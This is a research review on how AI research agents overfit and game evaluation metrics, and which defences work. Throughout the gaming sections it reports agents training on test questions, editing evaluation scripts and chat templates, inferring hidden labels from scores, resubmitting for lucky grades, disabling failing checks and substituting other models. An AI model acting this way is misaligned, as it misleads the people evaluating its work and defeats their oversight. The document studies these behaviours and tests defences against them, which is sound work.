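Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use test data only to check whether a new version beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder. Karpathy's loop decides whether to keep or revert a change in much the same way. But it requires no minimum margin of improvement and shows the agent the exact score, so the agent gets far more information than the Ladder would give it.

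The protection is weaker when the test set is small or when one participant has several accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a way to severely overfit the Ladder when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the test data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters for research agents because it is easy to run ten in parallel, and if they share notes, they are much like one participant with ten accounts.

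### Why old benchmarks held up

Popular benchmarks have stayed useful through years of repeated testing, which suggests that real searches don't come close to the worst case. The best-known test of this is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Researchers had been tuning models on the old sets for almost ten years. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

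Recht and colleagues argued that test-set reuse was not the main reason models scored lower on the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Later models had been tuned more against the original test images, so if overfitting were serious, their gains should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. A drop on a new test set can therefore be large without any overfitting to the old one.

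Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. The comparison was cleaner because Kaggle usually splits its public and private rows at random. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues had pointed to Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues did find more and larger gaps among the top submissions than chance would explain, but the gaps were typically below one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

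Among the exceptions, one competition with a large gap had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so they provided much less evidence than 4,000 independent examples would. In a third, the organisers confirmed that the public and private data were not equivalent samples. The most popular accuracy competition, by contrast, received 35,247 submissions and had 249,344 public test rows. If all those submissions had been fixed in advance, the formula above would put every public score within about half a percentage point of the true accuracy.

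Large test sets and the similarity between models partly explain why scores have stayed reliable. Mania and colleagues calculated that, with ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the usual guarantee keeps every score within one percentage point of its true value for about 257,000 models fixed in advance. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold. Both calculations apply only to models chosen without looking at earlier test scores, so they don't explain why scores stayed so reliable when researchers kept looking at them.

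### Can a good strategy fit into 32 tokens?

One possibility is that successful strategies are simple to describe. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but often ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. A list that short can't contain much information about individual test items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this on research agents, which are better suited to this than people because a fresh agent has no memory of an earlier search.

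The experiments used eight datasets. Five were for classification: census incomes, synthetic gene-expression data, the sentiment of film reviews, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three were for modelling text, generating images and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. One Claude Opus agent, the explorer, searched for up to several hundred iterations and saw its exact validation score each time. Whenever it set a new record, a second agent read its logs and condensed the strategy into at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this text and the training data, then trained a model without seeing any validation scores.

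The explorers made 41 record-setting checkpoints. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, on 38 of them. The three failures were two ImageNet checkpoints and one from CIFAR-10. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens did not change the count. In a separate test on one language-modelling strategy, performance remained stable at 16 tokens but fell sharply at eight, when the description lost details such as the batch size.

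The 5% margin is generous, though. On the sentiment task, a reproducer with a blank description reached 91.1% accuracy on the hidden data, and the best model from a related set of runs reached 94.3%. On the census task, the figures were 79.2% and 81.9%. Both relative differences are under 5%, so a blank description would probably have passed on these two tasks, which accounted for eight of the 38 successes. The gene-expression result is much stronger evidence, since a blank description reached only 61.8% and the search reached about 75%.

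The formal guarantee for the reproducers is also weak. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many 32-token texts that the margin for 5,000 test items is nearly 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely when the real descriptions used a narrow technical shorthand. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Their explanation therefore rests mainly on the experiment.

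In their other experiment, which has a more useful guarantee, they reran the searches with a stricter version of the Ladder that gave the explorer only one bit after each attempt, improved or not improved. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well on hidden data as those that had seen exact scores, or slightly better. For tasks like these, an evaluator could withhold exact scores with little or no loss in performance.

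To get the guarantee, they fixed a budget of 50 attempts and seven improvements in advance. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. By the $j$-th improvement, the agent has learned only when the other $j-1$ occurred among the remaining 49 attempts, so the number of possible histories is

$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}.$$

They divided the 5% chance of failure equally among the seven possible improvements, which puts $\delta_j = 0.05/7$ into the formula. With 5,000 validation items, the margins at the first and seventh improvements are

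$$\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 1 \times 7/0.05)}{10{,}000}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

$$\varepsilon_7 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 13{,}983{,}816 \times 7/0.05)}{10{,}000}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points.}$$

There are almost 14 million possible histories at the seventh improvement, the number of ways to choose six items from 49. Yet the margin only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of $M$. Reducing the final margin to one point would take about 110,000 validation items.

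For classification, a sharper version of the inequality narrows the margins by up to half when accuracy is high. On the five classification tasks, the margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and hidden scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points. In some cases the intervals at early and late checkpoints didn't overlap, so we can be 95% confident that the agent had made real progress. But a two-point margin is too wide to confirm a half-point improvement, and many changes late in a search are that small.

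### When the agent can reach the data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail. They gave the explorers direct access to the validation examples and answers, and told them that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise the validation score. On some tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden score.

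Reproducers working from 128-token descriptions could not match these gains. They fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. A failure to reproduce could therefore be a warning sign of overfitting. This was an easy test, however, because training on the answers is about the most blatant form of overfitting. An agent that used the validation data more subtly might produce a smaller gap, and nobody knows how many of those cases the method would catch.

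The stress test also shows when the counting argument fails. The argument requires that the agent learn about the validation data only through the feedback being counted. An agent that can open the file of 5,000 yes-or-no answers could find any of $2^{5{,}000}$ possible sets of answers, and the formula gives a useless margin of 59 points. The argument also fails if the validation data was in the model's training data, even when the file is hidden. Bertran and colleagues saw no sign of this contamination in their results but recommend using data collected after the model was trained.

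Agents that share a validation set must also share one budget of attempts, because all their attempts use the same data. In AIRA2, described by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, eight workers exchange programs and results through a common database, so a budget of 50 attempts has to cover all eight together. The budget must also be set before the run, because looking at a finished run and choosing the limits that give the narrowest margin is another selection that the formula doesn't include.

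The formula applies only to independent items from the same source, so it would not have helped in Shin's forecasting task, where the hidden test used later quarters.

### Freezing the winners

An evaluator who can't count how much feedback a search used can still freeze its results and test them once on new data. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research for Materials*, did this with 701 attempts on ten tasks from Matbench, a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials. The agent had each material's chemical formula in all ten tasks and its crystal structure in six.

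They ran seven searches of about 100 attempts each, using the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model. Each search could change only one part of the prediction program: the hand-made input features, the model, the way of encoding chemical elements, or (for the formula tasks) the training data. The agent's feedback was the average improvement over five splits of the data, so that one lucky split couldn't determine the search's direction. At the end of each search, they froze the winning code. For each task, they used the same visible scores to choose between the frozen winners and the original program. They scored all of the options on an outer holdout, which no agent had seen, only after making these choices.

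The option chosen from visible scores was also the best on the outer holdout for nine of the ten tasks. Uninformative visible scores would have produced about 2.3 matches on average. Across all pairs of options, the two sets of scores agreed on which was better in 67 cases and disagreed in eight, with one tie. Excluding the tie, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

The one wrong choice was on the structure task with the smallest test sample, predicting how easily thin layers peel off a crystal. New input features had cut the visible error by over 9%, from 42.85 to 38.79, but raised the error on the 128 outer cases from 25.53 to 26.11. One search's overall result also failed the outer test. Its new element encodings had improved the visible score by an average of 1.4% across the six structure tasks, but they made the outer error 3.0% worse. Without the outer test, a later researcher might have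 built on these encodings.

Nine out of ten is reassuring, but the final choice for each task was among only four or five frozen options, some of them very different. Ranking a few distinct approaches is much easier than ranking 100 small variations on one. Ning, Li and colleagues did not test the losing attempts on the outer holdout, so their result doesn't show whether each search had picked its own best attempt.

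They saw in the outer results that the feature and model changes helped on different structure tasks, so they combined the two without further tuning. The combination reduced error on the outer holdout by an average of 26.3%, compared with 19.0% when using the better of the two changes for each task. Selection bias is probably small because they tried only one combination. But they chose it based on the outer scores, so that holdout was no longer an untouched test. They also found a similar gain on Matbench's five official splits, though four of those splits reuse data from the original search.

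## How do research agents game their scores, and how often?

An agent can overfit without doing anything wrong, whereas gaming a metric means raising the score in a way that the evaluator didn't intend and that the instructions often forbid. The two can be hard to distinguish. An agent that changes a random seed and keeps the better result is overfitting, but if it notices that the score is noisy and then tries dozens of seeds, it is gaming the metric, even though the final code may look the same.

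### What agents exploit

Most reported cases exploit one of five things.

| What the agent exploits | What it does | Does the gain survive on new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the scorer | Submits near-identical work until one version gets a lucky score | No |
| A shortcut in the dataset | Predicts answers from an accidental pattern instead of doing the task | Only if the new data share the pattern |
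| Leaked answers | Learns correct answers from the scoring service or from leftover files | No |
| Test material in training data | Trains a model on the test questions or close copies | Mostly not |
| Another model | Submits a ready-made model instead of training the one supplied | Yes |

A hidden test with new questions exposes an agent that copied the old answers, but an agent that submitted somebody else's model can still score well, because that model really is better. To catch this, someone has to check where the model came from.

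Leaked answers can raise a score to 100%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents whose workspaces still contained files from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. On 47 contract-analysis cases, the agents that used these files scored 100%, while the same system scored 68.1% in a clean workspace without file access. Across six sets of cases, the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%, and the scores with leaked answers were all 100%. An agent that copied only the answers it was unsure about would be harder to notice than one with a perfect score.

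Some agents also tamper with the evaluation software, or produce the required result without using the skill that the test is meant to measure.

### Nine agents and an unlimited scoring service

Wen, Qiu and colleagues encountered several of these exploits in an Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had a team of agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The three tasks were predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, checking solutions to maths problems, and checking computer code.

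The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the agent's method, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

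Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues call the test data held-out, and they removed the labels from the agents' workspaces. But the agents could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and they got the PGR back each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore a visible score, and probably the best of a great many. But ordinary selection bias is unlikely to explain such a big lead. If the weak and strong models were 20 points apart, the agents' lead over the researchers would be about 15 points of accuracy, whereas picking the best of 1,000 equally good methods on 5,000 questions adds about two. The methods had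 mixed results on other data.

None of the researchers had predicted the exploits that the agents found:

- On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so agents could score well without judging any of the solutions.
- On the coding task, the solutions came from several language models. Agents learned to group the solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
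- Agents also wrote tests for the code and ran them. This would be good practice in most settings, but here it bypassed both the weak model and the strong one, so it told the researchers nothing about weak-to-strong supervision.
- Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next one.
- Some compared the scores of related submissions to infer the correct labels for the five test examples they were least sure about.

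On a test of 1,000 examples with a 20-point gap, correcting five wrong answers adds only half a point of accuracy, or 0.025 to the PGR, but an agent with unlimited submissions can repeat the process.

Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main result because it was the hardest of the three to game, so the shortcuts in the maths and coding data don't directly undermine the 0.97 result. But seed-picking and label inference can work on any task that uses the same scoring service.

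When the environment was patched, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around 10 across hundreds of hours of searching. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits reappeared. This is less surprising because selection bias falls slowly as the number of attempts is cut.

Methods that relied on the dataset shortcuts also did well on each task's second test set, which came from a different source or difficulty level. The second set therefore did not expose the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should try agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

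### Broken rules in PostTrainBench

Wen and colleagues describe the kinds of gaming they saw but don't give rates. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) counts cases. It gives an agent one GPU and ten hours to raise a small language model's score on a particular benchmark. The model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. A full set is 28 runs, one for each pairing of four models with seven benchmarks, and the leading agents each completed three sets, or 84 runs.

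The agents have unrestricted internet access, so they can often download the test questions. The rules forbid training on those questions, changing the evaluation script, and fine-tuning or submitting any other model. After each run, an AI judge based on GPT-5.1 Codex checks the code for test data or a disallowed model. If it finds either, the run gets the untrained model's score.

The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of the newly added agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 in its 84 runs, GPT-5.3 Codex had only one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

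Some of the cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a graduate-level science test and repeated them ten times, with a code comment stating that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and changed only the function names. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for a health benchmark and wrote training data to match. In another case, Opus used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test, which could easily have been accidental. In the only case of model substitution, Kimi submitted the original developer's finished model after its own training had repeatedly failed, and noted this in the script.

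Eight of Opus's 12 flags were on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and none involved SmolLM3, one of the four models. Opus's three full sets included 12 HumanEval runs, nine of them on the other three models. If every flag was for a different run, the judge flagged eight of those nine runs and only four of the remaining 75, so the overall rate of 14% describes neither group well.

Rank and colleagues note that Opus was both the best agent and the one flagged most often, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the benchmark with no flags. Kimi scored less than half as much as Opus, yet it cheated on four benchmarks in only 28 runs, so its rate of cheating may have been as high as Opus's.

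In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max seems to have lost track of a rule. The agents had a key for OpenAI's paid service, which they could use only for evaluation. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted in its reasoning that it couldn't use the service to generate training data. At hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used the service to do that. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see. The result is invalid even if the agent forgot the rule rather than deciding to ignore it.

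The judge's instructions cover only test data and disallowed models, so the judge can miss other violations. According to the changelog on the PostTrainBench website, the team had to redo some runs in March 2026 because agents had edited the chat template, the fixed format that turns a conversation into text for a model. The affected agents were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Rank and colleagues describe a related case in which Gemini 3 Pro changed the stated type of its trained model so that the evaluation script would apply a different template, and mentioned the change in its final message.

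The penalty treats a flagged run as if the agent had achieved nothing. This removes the run's false gain from the leaderboard, along with any honest gain. It probably doesn't deter agents, because their instructions list the rules but don't mention the judge or the penalty. Even an agent that knew about the penalty would have little to lose once its honest training had failed, as Kimi's had. Other benchmarks are harsher. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* gives zero to an attempt that exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online, and removes the whole submission for what it calls cheating.

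The conference version of *PostTrainBench* raises the best agent's score from 23.2% to 27.9% and lists the same kinds of violation.

### When the researcher misses it

Rank and colleagues were looking for gaming, but a researcher who only follows the scores may not notice it. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, ran groups of four to six Claude agents, typically for about 16 hours. The agents posted their results to a shared leaderboard of scores on supposedly held-out data. In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented combinations of concepts without damaging its other behaviour. The best score climbed steadily, and the researcher reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work.

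The team then copied the agents' conversations from various points in the run and asked each copy what it was working on. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a rival's. Another had decided that the public score was uninformative, so it was optimising the held-out score directly. A third had concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row. The overall result still held, which probably made this behaviour easier to miss.

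The results were much worse on another task, in which agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. A language model graded each version. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a high one. Telling them partway through to do proper research didn't stop them, and a second run with a different Claude model had the same result.

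The researcher dismissed that second run as worthless, which was also a mistake. One agent had restarted with no memory of the contest and begun collecting and analysing forum posts. It did this until it lost first place on the leaderboard, then went back to trying to raise its score.

The most successful of the three tasks required agents to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive later training. The metric failed because the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they wrote harder tests for themselves and used those to improve their methods. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run. The team believes the agents pursued the real aim because there was no score left to raise. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task, and asking agents about their goals works only if they answer honestly.

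CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its own evaluations had missed some gaming too. In late 2025, it searched old logs with an AI tool, and people checked each successful case. The tests covered programming and computer security, not research. On 40 security puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found published solutions three times and o3 once. On 498 tasks that involved fixing real software, o3 looked up the later, corrected code twice. o4-mini passed five tasks without properly fixing the bug, in one case by disabling the check that was failing.

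A third set contained 15 tasks in which the agent had to attack a server through a known vulnerability. Five models produced the required effect without using the vulnerability. GPT-4o, for example, was meant to crash a server with a specially designed request, but instead sent data until the server stopped responding.

Failed attempts to game the score were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one of the security puzzles, and none guessed correctly. All five models on the repair tasks edited the tests at least once. This had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before scoring.

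### Why the rates don't compare

The highest rates come from a benchmark that puts temptation in every task. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three artificial prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the visible score and fails on hidden data. In one, the records come in groups, such as many records from the same customer, and the value to predict for a record from group $e$ is

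$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The first term depends on the record's features $x$, so a model can learn it and apply it to any record. The offset $b_e$ is specific to each group. An agent can estimate it by averaging a group's values in the training data, but that doesn't help on the hidden test, where all the groups are new. The second task has near-copies of the test records in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%.

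Seven agents attempted 180 tasks each, and two AI judges classified an average of 57.1% of the runs as gaming. Five of the agents also appear in Rank and colleagues' PostTrainBench, and both studies ran each of them with the same software. PostTrainBench gives individual findings on cheating for three of the five.

| Agent | Gaming rate in BAITBENCH | Flags in PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 12 in 84 runs |
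| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | None in 84 runs |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | Four benchmarks affected in 28 runs |

Gemini looks much worse than Kimi in one study and much better in the other. We can't tell from these figures how prone a model is to gaming in general.

Gaming rates differ between the benchmarks partly because BAITBENCH supplies a shortcut in the data, while an agent in PostTrainBench usually has to fetch the test questions. Rates also varied within BAITBENCH, from 82.5% on the task with groups to 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with coin flips. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 records to 47.9% with 100,000, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data made the honest approach easier.

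The studies also define gaming differently. In the coin-flip task, agents often read the test labels and used them to compare models, though the instructions forbade this. The judges generally didn't count this as gaming unless the final solution depended on those labels. A stricter definition would have given a much higher rate. Rank and colleagues, by contrast, count even accidental contamination as reward hacking. They include a case where GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test questions because the dataset's publisher had put them in a section labelled "train".

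Misunderstanding can explain only part of the gaming in BAITBENCH. Adding a warning reduced the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and in the runs that both judges called gaming, six of the seven agents usually showed that they had recognised the problem. Some of the gaming was still arguably reasonable, because using a customer's past records is sensible if the same customers will appear again, and half the runs had no warning against it.

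The measured cheating rate also depends on which runs are counted. Kimi's low rate in BAITBENCH is partly due to inactivity, since 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments and so gave it little opportunity to cheat. Among the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

### What a detector can miss

Detectors differ in what they examine. PostTrainBench's judge reads code, and CAISI's tool searches transcripts. Terminal-Bench checks only successful attempts, so it would not count the failed guesses that CAISI found. A detector designed around known exploits may also miss new ones, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the exploits they found.

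Some of the known cases were easy to find because the agents described what they were doing in comments or final messages. An agent that copied the same questions without comment, or changed more than the function names, might have escaped detection. The published counts may therefore overrepresent careless or candid agents.

Prasad and colleagues could compare public scores with hidden ones. On the two tasks with numerical predictions, the median increase in error from the public to the hidden data was 1.005 for runs judged to be gaming and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this difference doesn't independently confirm that they were right. The method also requires hidden data without the shortcut, which Prasad and colleagues could guarantee because they had planted the shortcut themselves. In the weak-to-strong study, the second test set shared the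 shortcuts, so testing on different data didn't reveal them.

Judges can also disagree about the same evidence. BAITBENCH's two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but on the coin-flip task one found gaming in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. Under PostTrainBench's instructions, unclear overlap with the test data counts as a violation, so some flagged runs may have been false alarms.

A count of zero violations doesn't rule out gaming. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had an independent 3.5% chance of breaking the rules in each PostTrainBench run, a perfect judge would still have a 5% chance of finding no violations in 84 runs. If the judge caught only half of all violations, it would have the same 5% chance of finding none at a violation rate of 7%.

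## Which defences against gaming have been shown to work?

Most defences against metric gaming fix only one weakness. For example, locking the scoring code stops an agent from rewriting it, but the agent can still train on the test answers. Several defences have worked against the weakness they target, but most tests of these defences changed several things at once, so it's often unclear which change helped.

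### Matching each defence to a weakness

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, names five protections for the scoring of research agents:

- Sandbox isolation stops the agent from reading the hidden test answers.
- Metric-channel blackout stops it from working out those answers from the scores it gets back.
- Contamination checks look for shortcuts in the data and for differences between the training and held-out sets.
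- Variance control means running a method with several random seeds and reporting a confidence interval.
- Judge decoupling means that the model doing the scoring differs from the agent in family, prompt and context.

Akhbari matches four of these defences to exploits from Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. Agents exploited weak variance control by training with many seeds and keeping the best result. Inferring labels from the scores of related submissions defeats metric-channel blackout, running the unit tests defeats sandbox isolation, and using dataset shortcuts defeats contamination checks.

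This is a good way to find gaps, but Akhbari did not test the protections. Contamination checks look the least secure, because the shortcuts in Anthropic's study also worked on a second test set. The vocabulary has no separate name for reviewing an agent's code, or for searching with one score and selecting with another, but the table includes both.

| Weakness | Defence | What can still go wrong |
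|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit the scoring code | Score with a clean copy kept elsewhere | The agent trains on the test answers |
| The agent can read answers or earlier runs | Isolate the workspace | The answers are online or in the model's training data |
| Feedback reveals the answers | Return less information | The data contain a shortcut |
| Scores are noisy | Repeat the run or the measurement | The same error affects every repeat |
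| The search overfits the score that guides it | Select with a separate score | Repeated selection overfits that score too |
| The method breaks the rules | Review code before scoring and audit runs afterwards | The reviewer doesn't recognise the exploit |

### Locking the scorer and hiding the answers

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two of these defences separately and together. A scripted attack both changed the scoring code and read the test data during training. It was run 120 times under each arrangement for each of two language models, on tasks covering credit risk, images and film reviews.

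| Defence | Tampering with the scorer succeeds | Reading the test data succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring with a clean external copy | 0% | 100% |
| Blocking test files during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The numbers are clean because a script attacks the same way every time. Atinafu and Cohen also ran unscripted agents, which they asked only to improve the score. These agents changed the scoring code in half of their runs, but no change succeeded when the scorer was external. The agents used small, old models (TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen), and any edit to the evaluation file counted as an attempt, so some of the attempts may have been mistakes.

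Agents need to be isolated from other agents' work as well as from test data. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), agents at ARIA, a British research funding agency, had to discover the laws of invented worlds by experiment. When old logs were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of experimenting.

Askarbekuly and colleagues had similar trouble in their study of Quran recitations. One Codex run used the shared version-control history to read a Claude run's unfinished solution. Twice, Claude runs saved notes for "future runs on this repo" in the agent's long-term memory. The notes had no effect, but only because no later run used the same folder path.

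The instructions did not forbid any of this. Both teams responded by removing access instead of adding a rule. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project, with no shared history and no test data on the disk.

### The same agents with the loophole open and closed

The Quran study also includes a before-and-after comparison. Askarbekuly and colleagues gave Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) the same blank program and instructions. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The score was the total error, and the blank program scored 2.0.

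In the first study, the agents optimised their score on the full dataset. Whenever the program made a mistake, the failure report printed the correct verse. The instructions did not forbid copying these answers into the program.

Both agents developed much the same general method for matching a transcript to the text. After 13 experiments, Codex was modestly ahead, with errors of 0.026 to 0.044 against 0.062 to 0.088 for Claude. Claude stopped around then and declined to write special cases for individual recordings. Codex carried on for up to 30 experiments and did write them. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. The count includes every verse number in the code, so a few could be legitimate constants.

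For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes. They kept 107 recordings hidden and left 151 visible, removed the correct verses from the failure reports, told both agents about the hidden set, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's final programs then contained no memorised verse numbers.

| Average error | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Visible data, loophole open | 0.078 | 0.007 |
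| Visible data, loophole closed | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Hidden data, loophole closed | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Hidden data, ignoring failures to reject non-recitations | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex looks worse than Claude on the hidden data because one of its runs accepted a single recording that wasn't a recitation. The hidden set had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that run's error. Without it, Codex was better than Claude and more consistent. The mistake also accounts for most of the difference in overfitting. Codex's error rose by 0.231 from visible to hidden data, compared with 0.052 for Claude, but without the mistake the rise is about 0.065.

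Memorised answers fell from dozens to none in all three runs, which is a large effect. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that "literal memorization vanishes with one paragraph of disclosure", but the experiment can't show this, as they acknowledge earlier, because disclosure was only one of the four changes. Removing the answers from the failure reports is at least as likely an explanation, since Codex had been copying them from there.

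Closing the loophole didn't prevent useful work. The best solution had a hidden error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built program it later replaced in a real application. Most of the older program's error came from accepting one non-recitation; without that mistake, its error was 0.26. The team used hidden scores to choose which solution to deploy, so 0.079 probably understates the true error slightly.

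### Choosing successors with a private grade

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues used separate scores for search and selection in a more ambitious setting. Their system, AIDE², rewrites a research agent's code to make the agent better at research. They work at Weco AI, which sells such agents.

AIDE² has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a fixed set of tasks, sees a public score for each attempt, and returns one solution per task. The system scores those solutions on private data, and the average is the agent's grade:

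$$G = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}$$

Here $G$ is the grade, $T$ is the number of tasks, and $s_1$ to $s_T$ are the private scores of the solutions the agent returned. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, the next rewrite starts from it. Every version has the same budget for each task, so it can't get a better grade by using more resources.

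In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites. Seven set new records, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The grade is hidden only from the agent in the inner loop. The outer loop receives it after every rewrite and keeps the highest-scoring version, so the 0.778 probably includes some selection bias. The results on four outside benchmarks are better evidence because they did not influence which rewrite was kept. The table gives each average with its standard error.

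| Benchmark | Original agent | After rewrite 47 | Final agent (rewrite 85) | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest score) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench Lite (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

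The final agent beat the original on all four outside benchmarks. It was clearly better than Weco's agent on ALE-Bench, which consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, and about level with it on MLE-bench and FML-Bench. The weather result, which looks large, comes from only three runs on a single task. The rewrites accepted after number 47 raised the private grade further but brought a clear gain on only one outside benchmark, ALE-Bench. We would expect this if the later gains in the grade were partly luck or specific to the selection tasks.

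Srikanth and colleagues then tested for gaming on a kind of task the loop had never used. The agent had to write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor, and it saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel in training a real model. They counted a case as gaming if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed in training or kept less than half the speedup.

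Across 38 combinations of kernel and model, the rate fell from 55% (21 cases) for the original agent to 39% after rewrite 47 and 32% (12 cases) for the final one. The rate for Weco's own agent was 39% (15 cases). The drop from the original agent is probably real, but the final agent's three-case lead over Weco's could easily be chance.

No comparison run chose rewrites by public score, so we can't tell whether the private grade reduced gaming or whether any successful series of rewrites would have done so. The definition of gaming also depends only on results. A kernel that the agent wrote in good faith counts as gaming if it works badly in training, and an agent that finds no speedup can't be counted at all.

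We also don't know which rewrite was responsible. Every coding prompt in the final agent states that a private split will decide the score. The agent also tries a wider range of strategies and keeps its prompts short. Another addition, a rule meant to avoid picking solutions with lucky scores, can't be the cause, because it never changed which solution the agent chose when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks.

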